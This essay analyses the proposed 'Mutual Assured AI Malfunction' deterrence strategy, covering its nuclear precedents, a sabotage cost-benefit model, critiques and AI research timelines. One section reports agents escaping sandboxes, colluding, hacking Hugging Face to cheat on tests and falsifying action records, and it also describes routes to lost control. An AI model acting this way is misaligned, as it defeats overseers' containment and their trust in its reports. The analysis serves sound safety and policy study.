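# Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: deterring a race to superintelligence by the threat of sabotage

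## The 2025 proposal and the nuclear ideas behind it

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence in which any state that seeks dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) coined the term in *Superintelligence Strategy* and modelled the idea on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which either nuclear superpower could have destroyed the other even after being attacked. They argue that the major powers are already drifting into something similar over AI, and that states could keep it stable with some care.

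Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. Hendrycks and colleagues posted the long "expert version" of the paper on 7 March 2025 and revised it on 14 April; a shorter version is for general readers. The paper is written for people who make or advise on national security policy, and the center recommends the expert version to policy professionals in particular in its *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. Hendrycks also presented the paper to AI safety researchers in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), a post on the discussion site Alignment Forum. The moderator who featured the post had "pretty substantial critiques" but thought the paper was a great effort at explaining the danger to the US government.

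Hendrycks explained the timing in a podcast interview that same month, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). AI systems trained to reason step by step were improving quickly at software engineering and science, and he expected officials to start asking what to do about them, perhaps within months. He wanted there to be "at least something lying around" when they did. He also thought the contest between the United States and China had become much closer over the previous year, so a strategy that depended on a large American lead no longer looked safe to him.

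The strategy has three lines of effort. Deterrence, which includes MAIM, is meant to keep the great powers from pursuing destabilising AI projects. Nonproliferation is meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states, chiefly by tracking advanced chips, guarding trained models against theft and building safeguards into AI services. Competitiveness is meant to keep a state strong in the meantime by adopting AI in its armed forces, making high-end chips at home so that a crisis over Taiwan does not cut off the supply, setting legal rules for AI agents, and softening the political shock of automation. States are supposed to go on competing in AI and hold back only from projects that could put one of them in command of the rest.

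The authors worry most about a project to build superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This is a much higher standard than people usually set for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that some people apply it to a system able to do the intellectual work of a typical person. A superintelligence would outdo the world's experts at weapons research, running a business and AI research itself.

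### Deterrence and the second strike

To deter someone is to discourage them from an act by attaching a harmful consequence to it. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, David Abecassis explains that one side draws a red line and threatens a response if the other crosses it. The threat must be credible, meaning the other side believes that the threatening state can carry it out and will do so, however much that harms the threatening state itself. The harm the other side expects must also outweigh what it hopes to gain.

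Deterrence can work by denial or by punishment. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail. Abecassis gives the example of arming an ally so that an invader expects to be beaten back. Deterrence by punishment leaves the aggressor worse off even if the act succeeds, by harming something else the aggressor values, as economic sanctions do. In the case of AI, a cyberattack that ruins a rival's training run (the long computation that produces a model) is denial, while a threat against assets unrelated to AI is punishment.

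Nuclear deterrence between the superpowers rested on the threat of punishment. Neither side could stop a large missile attack, but each could make sure that enough of its own weapons would survive to destroy the attacker. Strategists call this ability a secure second strike. It depends on weapons that are hard to find or hard to destroy, such as missiles on submarines, on mobile launchers or in hardened silos. When both sides have a secure second strike, neither gains anything by striking first. This condition is called mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

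Defences can therefore be more dangerous than weapons. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of them. The remaining 100 could still devastate the attacker, so the attack makes no sense. But suppose the attacker also has a missile shield that can stop 95 warheads. The shield would do little against a full salvo of 1,000, but it would let through only five of the 100 that survive a first strike, and an attacker might accept that risk. Knowing this, the other country has a reason to build more missiles or to fire early in a crisis. Hendrycks used the same logic in the interview when he gave a breakthrough in missile defence as one example of how superintelligence could upset the nuclear balance.

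The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with the problem in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted the defences each could build against the other's missiles. Each government in effect agreed to leave itself open to retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the treaty as a precedent because MAIM also depends on both sides staying vulnerable, in this case to sabotage of their AI projects by the other.

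Under MAD, a state would retaliate after a nuclear attack, too late to undo the damage, whereas under MAIM it would sabotage an AI project before the project was finished or had harmed anyone. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he chose the acronym largely as an allusion, and that there were "many differences" from the nuclear case. He said both cases involve a shared vulnerability, which also exists between states whose power grids and financial systems are open to each other's cyberattacks.

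### Earlier cases for striking first

An attack on an unfinished project is preventive action, meaning force used now against a threat expected later. Strategists distinguish it from pre-emption, which is force used against an attack that seems about to begin. Ideally, a deterrence regime never leads to a preventive attack, because the prospect of one keeps the rival from starting. The wording on this point changed slightly between versions. The executive summary that Hendrycks posted in March 2025 says that states "may preventively sabotage" competing projects, while the April revision says that they "may threaten to sabotage" them. In the expert version's question-and-answer section, the authors also deny that they are advocating attacks.

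The proposal's main historical example of similar reasoning is the American response to China's nuclear programme. Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstructed the episode from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. One of President Kennedy's advisers recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. Kennedy raised the matter with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at their Vienna summit in June 1961, without success. His administration then sent spy planes and satellites over China's nuclear sites, drew up contingency plans for air attacks, and explored a commando raid with the Nationalist government on Taiwan.

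The documents in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) show how far the planning went and why it stopped. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the secretary of defense a list of ways to make China accept a nuclear test ban, from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on weapons facilities. They conceded that there was "no guarantee" any of it would work. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, opposed a strike. He argued that a nuclear China would be less reckless than his colleagues feared, that the United States could not be sure of destroying everything, that China could rebuild what it lost, and that the political damage would be heavy and long-lasting. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers opposed unprovoked action by the United States alone, but were still open to acting jointly with the Soviet Union. The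 Soviets were not interested, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb and were surprised that it used enriched uranium. Burr and Richelson conclude that President Johnson had by then tacitly decided to live with a nuclear-armed China.

The other precedent is the philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a peace campaigner, whom Hendrycks and colleagues cite in a single line as a supporter of preventive war against the Soviet Union. Perkins (1994), the source they cite, examined Russell's speeches and articles from 1945 to 1948 in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* and found no call for an immediate attack. Russell wanted an ultimatum issued while only the West had atomic bombs. The Soviet government would have to accept international control of atomic energy, or join a world government, or face war. In public he mostly expected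 the threat to work, telling an audience in December 1947 that he was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce." By May 1948 he was gloomier, and wrote in a private letter that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. The philosopher David Blitz reads the record similarly in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, calling the policy a conditional threat of war meant to prevent one. On this reading, Russell is a closer match for MAIM than the one-line citation suggests, since he too hoped that a threat of force would make using it unnecessary.

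### Three strategies the authors reject

Hendrycks and colleagues present their plan as an alternative to three others circulating by early 2025. One is to impose no restraints. Its supporters oppose mandatory safety testing and chip export controls. They believe AI helps defenders more than attackers, so they want developers to keep releasing capable models for anyone to download. Hendrycks and colleagues do not consider this a credible security policy, because it would make chips and powerful models available to rival states and terrorists.

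The opposite plan is a voluntary moratorium, in which AI developers would stop either immediately or when tests show that a model has acquired a hazardous ability such as advanced hacking. *Superintelligence Strategy* objects that armed forces want those abilities, so a test result that alarms a safety researcher may look to a general like a reason to continue. A treaty alone would not change this. Without a way to verify compliance, each government would suspect the others of working in secret and would carry on. Some would also break the treaty if it were not backed by a threat of force.

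In a 2023 article in *TIME* magazine, which Abecassis describes in MIRI's essay, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international agreement to halt frontier AI development. If a country outside the agreement continued anyway, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." Abecassis points out that this plan assumes outsiders can observe progress towards smarter-than-human AI and interrupt it early enough to matter. MAIM requires similar intelligence and sabotage capabilities, but Yudkowsky's strikes would enforce a common rule against building such systems. MAIM does not need a common rule to begin with, because each state threatens its rivals out of concern for its own survival, and the threat covers only destabilising projects.

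The third plan is for a government to build superintelligence before anyone else by gathering chips, money and researchers into one national project. It would then use the superintelligence to gain what the MAIM paper calls a strategic monopoly, a degree of power over all other states that would cancel even their nuclear deterrents. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made such a project the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (November 2024). It urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The executive branch would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and datacentre companies, and the secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts an order at the front of a supplier's queue. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report, and two of them were still arguing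 for the project in an interview for Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), a month before the MAIM paper appeared.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the proposal by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission as a plan to build superintelligence. The commission did not use that word, but it defined AGI as a system that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task," so the two terms are closer in meaning than they appear.

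*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects the project because rivals would not let it finish. Satellites would spot a datacentre on that scale, which would be easy to target, and Hendrycks said in the interview that people would notice if several hundred top researchers went missing. Secrecy would also be hard to keep because many researchers at American laboratories have family in rival countries, he wrote in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, and many others would fail to get a security clearance. Keeping out a determined superpower's spies would take so much time and money that it would reduce the American lead the project was supposed to secure. Above all, Hendrycks expects other governments to treat an American superintelligence as a threat to their existence whether or not the Americans could control it.

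## How rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI become one case

People who fear that China will build superintelligence and use it may want the United States to build it faster, while people who fear that nobody could control a superintelligence may want every project to slow down. Hendrycks and colleagues want a strategy that both groups can support. They also worry that terrorists will obtain dangerous AI, so they treat rival states, rogue actors (their term for terrorist groups and small pariah states) and uncontrolled AI systems as three threats to national security.

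The threat from rival states is partly economic. If AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a country's wealth will depend heavily on how many advanced chips it has to run them. The threat is also military. "Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that AI will speed up weapons research, and it distinguishes two degrees of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its rivals while their nuclear deterrents still worked, for example with a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure all at once. A strategic monopoly would also undermine those deterrents, perhaps by revealing where submarines and mobile launchers are hiding. Critics dispute whether superintelligence would be that decisive.

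Terrorists are a threat because AI could supply expertise they lack. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring over 5,000, although its members had limited expertise. With step-by-step help from an AI, a similar group might make a pathogen, which would keep spreading after a small release. Power grids and water systems are the other likely targets. Their operators often leave known software flaws unfixed for years because the systems have to keep running or the company that wrote the software has closed. AI would not need to be superintelligent to help with such attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2025 that some leading AI systems, when they lacked bioweapons safeguards, already scored above experts on many virology tests.

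*Superintelligence Strategy* describes three ways to lose control of AI: structural, intentional and accidental. On the structural route, companies and armed forces gradually hand decisions to AI because competitors who do so move faster. Eventually, switching the systems off would cost too much, and people have lost the skills to take over. No AI has to seize power for this to happen. On the intentional route, one person releases a capable agent without safeguards and tells it to survive and spread. The agent might then steal money online, as North Korea's hackers do, and copy itself to datacentres around the world.

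A state could lose control of AI by accident through an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which many AIs design the next generation. *Superintelligence Strategy* imagines an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. People could not follow the work at that pace, and they could not safely rehearse the later stages, since a realistic rehearsal would carry the same danger. If a state ran a recursion at full speed with the best safeguards of early 2025, the paper judges that losing control would be "highly likely and the default".

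### Six dangers and their responses

To match threats with responses, Hendrycks and colleagues divide them into six dangers: the economic and military threats from states, terrorism, and three routes to loss of control.

| Danger | Response | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting basis of economic power | Competitiveness | Making AI chips at home |
| Destabilising superweapons | Deterrence | The threat of sabotage (MAIM) |
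| Terrorism | Nonproliferation | Tracking chips, guarding models against theft, safeguards in AI services |
| Unleashed AI agents | Nonproliferation | The same controls on chips, models and services |
| Gradual erosion of control | Competitiveness | AI forecasts for decision-makers, legal duties for AI agents |
| Loss of control over a recursion | Deterrence | The threat of sabotage (MAIM) |

Deterrence therefore covers only superweapons and recursion, which belong together because the same project could produce both. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, calls a recursion the most plausible path to AI dominance and also a plausible path to losing control of the resulting AI. Such a project would be hard to hide, and there would be a government backing it or with authority over it that can weigh a threat.

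One person with a stolen model could unleash an uncontrolled AI agent. Threatening a government would do little to stop that person, so *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes keeping models out of such people's hands. Its general rule is to use deterrence to influence what states intend to do and nonproliferation to limit what less predictable actors are able to do.

*Superintelligence Strategy* puts its response to the erosion of control under competitiveness, which is odd because competition causes that erosion by punishing anyone who keeps humans in charge. It suggests that accurate AI forecasts could help leaders understand what is going on, and it proposes a legal requirement that AI agents serve the interests of the people they work for and keep them reasonably informed. Both measures might help a minister or a manager who still makes the decisions, but they don't remove the pressure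 to hand those decisions to AI. The same chapter recommends building AI into military command and cyber operations, while warning that oversight could shrink to a person clicking "accept" over and over. As a compromise, it calls for explicit human approval of severe or escalatory attacks and puts less emphasis on individual small engagements. Sabotage would not help here either, because a rival could not disable a whole economy's dependence on AI as it could a single project.

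### The two-branch argument

The fear of domination and the fear of lost control both give states reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence. If the rival loses control of it, every other state is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it could dominate them. Other states therefore have reason to stop the project in either case, even if they disagree about which is more likely.

The racing state's good intentions make little difference. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Even a sincere promise would not prevent an accident.

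A third possibility, which Hendrycks and colleagues include when they map how an American crash programme might end, is that the project falls short. On one path, China does not sabotage the project and the Americans keep control of their recursion, but they get neither a superintelligence nor a superweapon. Beijing still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation. So a state deciding whether to sabotage a rival also has to consider how likely the rival is to succeed.

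A short calculation shows what the argument needs. Let *s* be the probability that the rival succeeds in building superintelligence, and *c* the probability that it then loses control of it. The other state suffers a harm *L* if the rival loses control and *D* if the rival keeps control and dominates it. Before any sabotage, the harm it should expect is

*s* · [*c*·*L* + (1 − *c*)·*D*].

Now suppose that sabotage cuts the rival's chance of success by a fraction *r*, so that *s* falls to (1 − *r*)·*s*. Sabotage also has a cost *K*, which includes the operation itself, any retaliation and the risk of a wider conflict. It is worth doing when

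*r* · *s* · [*c*·*L* + (1 − *c*)·*D*] > *K*.

In an invented example, the rival has a 30% chance of success, and sabotage would halve that chance but cause 10 units of harm. If losing control and being dominated are equally bad, at 100 units each, the bracket comes to 100*c* + 100(1 − *c*), which is 100 for any value of *c*. Sabotage then avoids 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15 units of harm, more than the 10 it causes, so it is worthwhile. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 1% gets the same answer as someone who puts it at 90%.

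*L* and *D* do not have to be equal for this to work. Dividing both sides by *r*·*s* shows that the bracket has to exceed *K*/(*r*·*s*), which is about 67 with these numbers. The bracket is a weighted average of *L* and *D*, so it lies between them. Sabotage is therefore worthwhile whatever the chance of losing control if both harms are above 67, and never worthwhile if both are below it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a rival's project threatens other states' survival whether or not control is lost, which in effect places both harms far above this threshold.

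### When the disagreement about AI risk returns

The disagreement returns when the bar lies between the two harms. In the table, the rival, the sabotage and the cost of 10 stay the same, but one person thinks loss of control is unlikely (*c* = 0.05) and the other thinks it is more likely than not (*c* = 0.6).

| *L* | *D* | Harm avoided if *c* = 0.05 | Harm avoided if *c* = 0.6 | Worth a cost of 10? |
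|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 15.0 | 15.0 | For both |
| 400 | 80 | 14.4 | 40.8 | For both |
| 100 | 40 | 6.5 | 11.4 | Only if *c* = 0.6 |
| 40 | 100 | 14.6 | 9.6 | Only if *c* = 0.05 |

The third row describes a state that expects domination to be bad but survivable. That state should sabotage the project only if it puts the chance of lost control above about 44%. In the last row, the state thinks "losing control" would mean a damaging accident that people could eventually contain. A higher chance of an accident then makes sabotage less attractive, because a project that fails is less dangerous to others than one that works.

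The bar also depends on the cost of the sabotage. Quietly spoiling a training run might cost 1 unit, which lowers the bar to about 7, and hardly anyone who takes superintelligence seriously would object. An airstrike that might start a war could cost 40, which raises the bar to about 267. In the second row's state, where *L* is 400 and *D* is 80, officials would all approve the original operation, whatever they thought about AI risk. They would split over the airstrike, which makes sense only if the chance of losing control is above roughly 58%. So agreement on low-cost, covert sabotage does not extend to the more violent options that a state may need to hold in reserve as a deterrent.

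Allies have little reason to fear domination, but Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even they would be gravely concerned if a state started a recursion, because a loss of control would endanger them too. That is right, but with *D* near zero, only the loss-of-control branch applies to an ally. Whether it would do more than protest then depends almost entirely on *c*, which the two-branch argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

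The formula also assumes that sabotage does not change *c*, but it may. Safety tests and human review slow a project down, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that competition can lead developers to neglect them. A state that has just lost months to sabotage might cut them further to catch up. Suppose *L* is 100, *D* is 40 and *c* starts at 0.5. Sabotage then prevents 10.5 units of harm, just enough to justify a cost of 10. If the rush to catch up raises *c* to 0.7, sabotage prevents only 8.7 units and is no longer worth it. The threat of sabotage could also lower *c*. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to tie their threats to especially risky methods, above all recursion, so that a determined rival chooses safer ones. Which effect is larger depends on how the racing state responds to the threat.

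A state that puts *c* near zero is left with the domination branch, so it compares *r*·*s*·*D* with *K*. If it fears domination enough, it will still want to stop a rival, but it has no comparable reason to stop its own project, because it fears domination only by other people's superintelligence. Fear of losing control would give it such a reason, since that fear applies to everyone's superintelligence, including its own.

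Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that, without coordination, whether a state starts a recursion depends on how likely it thinks it is to lose control. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and worry that officials who think the same way about AI would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. By their account, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million on the acceptable risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, and they want governments to stay close to that limit. Two governments could therefore agree completely about sabotaging each other and still disagree about whether to race, which affects what the proposal as a whole encourages them to do.

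### Dangers that strikes between states do not reach

Terrorism fits the combined case less well. A group planning a biological attack has no superintelligence project to sabotage, and would probably use a model that somebody else had built. Lowering a rival state's chance of building superintelligence does not affect the models that already exist. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, which is why they assign terrorism to nonproliferation. The practical link with deterrence is the supply of chips. A pariah state or extremist faction with enough chips could run a dangerous project of its own, and the threats that restrain the great powers might not restrain it. Stopping chip smuggling keeps such projects in the hands of governments that respond to threats. The danger from terrorists is therefore a good reason to adopt the whole strategy, but it adds little to the case for sabotage.

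Michael Mazarr, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, takes the objection further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He separates sudden, decisive risks from those that build up gradually. He expects AI to improve in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so he thinks a sudden grab for total power is unlikely. He sees a greater danger in a series of separate emergencies, such as a terrorist trying to make a lethal pathogen, a large cyberattack on infrastructure, or an AI model causing serious harm on its own. Few of the deliberate attacks would come from a great power, and none would give one country control over the rest. The United States and China could not remedy any of these emergencies by striking each other's AI projects.

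Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the two governments would promise to leave each other's AI progress alone. They would watch closely for accidents and misuse, and the United States would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, he wants society to become better at absorbing damage, through stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and preparation for disasters.

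Part of Mazarr's criticism is mistaken. He reads the paper as offering MAIM as a way to reduce all three dangers, but it applies MAIM to only two of the six dangers in its table. The paper also calls for stronger infrastructure and stockpiles of protective equipment, and it treats nonproliferation partly as a way to buy time for these measures. Its position on terrorism is fairly close to Mazarr's.

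The objection is stronger when applied to loss of control. Deterrence covers accidents in a recursion, but AI systems might also do serious harm during ordinary development and testing, long before anyone starts one. That harm would be the same whether or not a rival sabotaged the race to superintelligence, so it would not affect the rival's decision. How much this matters depends on the pace of AI progress. Mazarr concedes that his view could change if there were a single, profound threshold on the way to superintelligence, and a successful recursion might be such a threshold.

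### The containment failures of 2026

By late 2026 there was evidence about accidents in ordinary development. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a *Frontier Risk Report* in May, using internal models and non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some, the agents broke out of sandboxes, the isolated computing environments developers run them in, or tried to hide what they had done.

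The most serious case came two months later at OpenAI, which was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found flaws in a shared internal service, used it to exchange messages and reach the internet, and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

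The agents were trying to cheat on the test. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those may have been impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Most of the agents already had the correct answer but carried on because they wrongly believed the scoring system would also check how they had found it, so the attack did not improve their scores.

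OpenAI had missed earlier signs. An agent left the first note for other agents during a training run on 12 May, and one team noticed some of the forbidden activity later that month. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the full story, and the company made its involvement public two days later.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the attack on Hugging Face. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. In roughly 7% of the transcripts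 the researchers assessed, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions, though only on a small scale. The investigation mostly covered one week in July, and there was so much material that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, found in a review of 141,006 test runs, in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. These were not escapes in the same sense, because a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the internet connection open. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and they mostly took the real systems they found for part of the exercise. In one incident, a model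 released a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the package registry removed it.

The three models behaved differently when they encountered signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Claude Opus 4.7, continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that the targets were real but then convinced itself otherwise, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (training a model to pursue the right goals). In a later update, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence.

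These events are limited evidence for the loss-of-control branch. None was a recursion, and people stopped the agents once they understood what was happening. The agents also had fewer safeguards than the models customers use. OpenAI later found that its normal ChatGPT setup could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure on this test more than a hundredfold. It also calculated that its newer monitoring would have alerted the security team over a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A hacking incident that ends within weeks does not give a value for *c*, which in the saboteur's formula is the chance of losing control of a superintelligence.

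Still, Hendrycks and colleagues had worried about two of the failures. They suggest isolating AIs from the outside world as one safeguard for anyone attempting a recursion, but at OpenAI isolation failed against systems well short of superintelligence. They also argue that controlling a population of AIs is a different and harder problem than controlling one. At OpenAI, agents that were meant to work separately formed a group, and some dropped their objections to the attack when another agent gave the order.

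Such an accident does not fit well in the table of dangers and responses, since nobody released the agents on purpose and no recursion was under way. The paper's nonproliferation chapter has the relevant advice, which is to contain and monitor AI during development. A developer has to do this itself, and sabotage by another country would not have done it for OpenAI. The incidents support Mazarr on this point.

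The evidence is more ambiguous on whether competition makes developers careless. OpenAI paused some of its training, moved staff to safety work and kept its largest planned training run on hold, at what it called "significant cost and delays". *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn 2026, *Fortune*) reports that agents escaped a sandbox again in September, despite the first repairs, and that the company paused training once more. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity, called the July attack a major warning shot that might be the last. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out several layers of protection, from sandboxes during research to monitoring after release.

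A government that thought the chance of losing control was near zero now has reason to raise its estimate. The incidents involved OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both American, so they give Washington and Beijing evidence about the risk from American projects in particular. If Chinese officials think a loss of control would be worse than American domination, they now have a stronger case for sabotage.

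## Whether one state's superintelligence would be decisive

A state has most to fear from a rival's superintelligence if the rival could use it to dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues think this could happen in four steps. First, AI systems would take over AI research and speed up progress. Second, the country where this happened first would pull away from the others. Third, it would use its better AI to design weapons they could not match. Fourth, those weapons would give it either subnuclear dominance, which would leave rivals' nuclear deterrents intact, or a strategic monopoly, which would overcome them.

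Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate a recursion with 10,000 fast AI researchers that would do the work of a million people, yet they assume only a tenfold speedup. Such a large discount makes sense because researchers also need computing time to test their ideas, and copying the researchers does not create more chips. They think even a recursion that never became explosive could put a state ahead of its rivals, and that its lead might then last for years or indefinitely.

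Some AI developers expect something similar. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help build smarter AI.

### What a six-month lead is worth

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, AI policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any country would get far enough ahead for its superintelligence to be decisive. The United States led from 2022 to 2025, but AI improved at a pace others could absorb, and China stayed about six months behind. Without a sudden jump in capabilities, there may never be a large gap to exploit.

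Adam Khoja replied in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article that the danger to a state depends on the gap between its AI and its rival's, not on how capable either is in absolute terms. He accepted that if the gap were certain to stay small, both sides would have less reason to sabotage each other. But when progress is fast, he argued, a state that is only slightly ahead in time can have a much more capable AI.

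An "old year" is the amount AI improves in a year at the pace before a recursion. If both countries advance at *r* old years per calendar year, and one follows the other by *t* calendar years, the gap between them is *r* × *t* old years. A six-month lead is therefore worth half an old year at the normal pace and five old years at ten times that pace.

The next table shows such a speedup in two countries. The leader starts a recursion at month 0 that makes progress ten times faster, and the follower starts its own six months later. Each recursion lasts a year, after which progress returns to the old pace. The figures are years of progress at the old pace, measured from the follower's position at month 0.

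| Month | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 11.0 | 10.5 | 0.5 |

The gap grows tenfold in six months, which supports Khoja, but it also closes again. The follower reaches every level of capability exactly six months after the leader, so the leader has to do something decisive while the gap is wide. Hendrycks and Khoja note that, in most projections, a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence. If the recursion took two years, a country six months behind would be well into its own before the leader finished.

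Some assumptions behind the table favor the follower, namely that it has enough chips for an equally fast recursion, that nobody stops it from starting one, and that progress slows down again. If the pace kept rising to 100 times the old one, six months would bring as much progress as 50 years at the old pace.

Theft would help the follower. A trained model is a set of files, and Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal one under current security if it wanted to. Khoja replied that theft is arguably a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap. That is a fair point about what counts as a maiming attack, but it doesn't make the leader's advantage any safer. The thief's supply of chips would limit how much it gained. A country that stole the AI researcher in the paper's example but had the chips to run only 1,000 copies would have a tenth of the leader's workforce.

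### How close AI is to doing its own research

A recursion needs AI that can do research without people. The best-known measure of progress towards this is METR's time horizon. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long a skilled person needs for it. A model's horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if the leader's best model had a horizon of 27 hours, the best model of a developer six months behind would have a horizon of about eight and a half hours.

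The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. Nobody knows exactly how long each task takes a person, and on some tasks every person who tried has failed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

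Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to convert the time a task takes a human into its difficulty for an AI. Difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so moving from three minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours.

Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the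 bar" on the design task, while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

Work inside AI companies is also harder than the benchmark. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. A success rate just under half suggests a horizon of a few hours for that research, well short of 27 hours. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), extrapolations from METR's chart overestimate the length of real task that models complete 80% of the time, by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI gave six leading models some of its own work, and none met the standard it sets for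 employees.

AI can speed up research long before it can do all of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this speedup using non-public information. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is right and rivals have sped up equally, a six-month lead already amounts to about a year of progress at the earlier pace.

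OpenAI has not yet fully automated its research. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system for well-defined research tasks of up to a few days under human direction. Staff still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Whether AI has the judgment to run research

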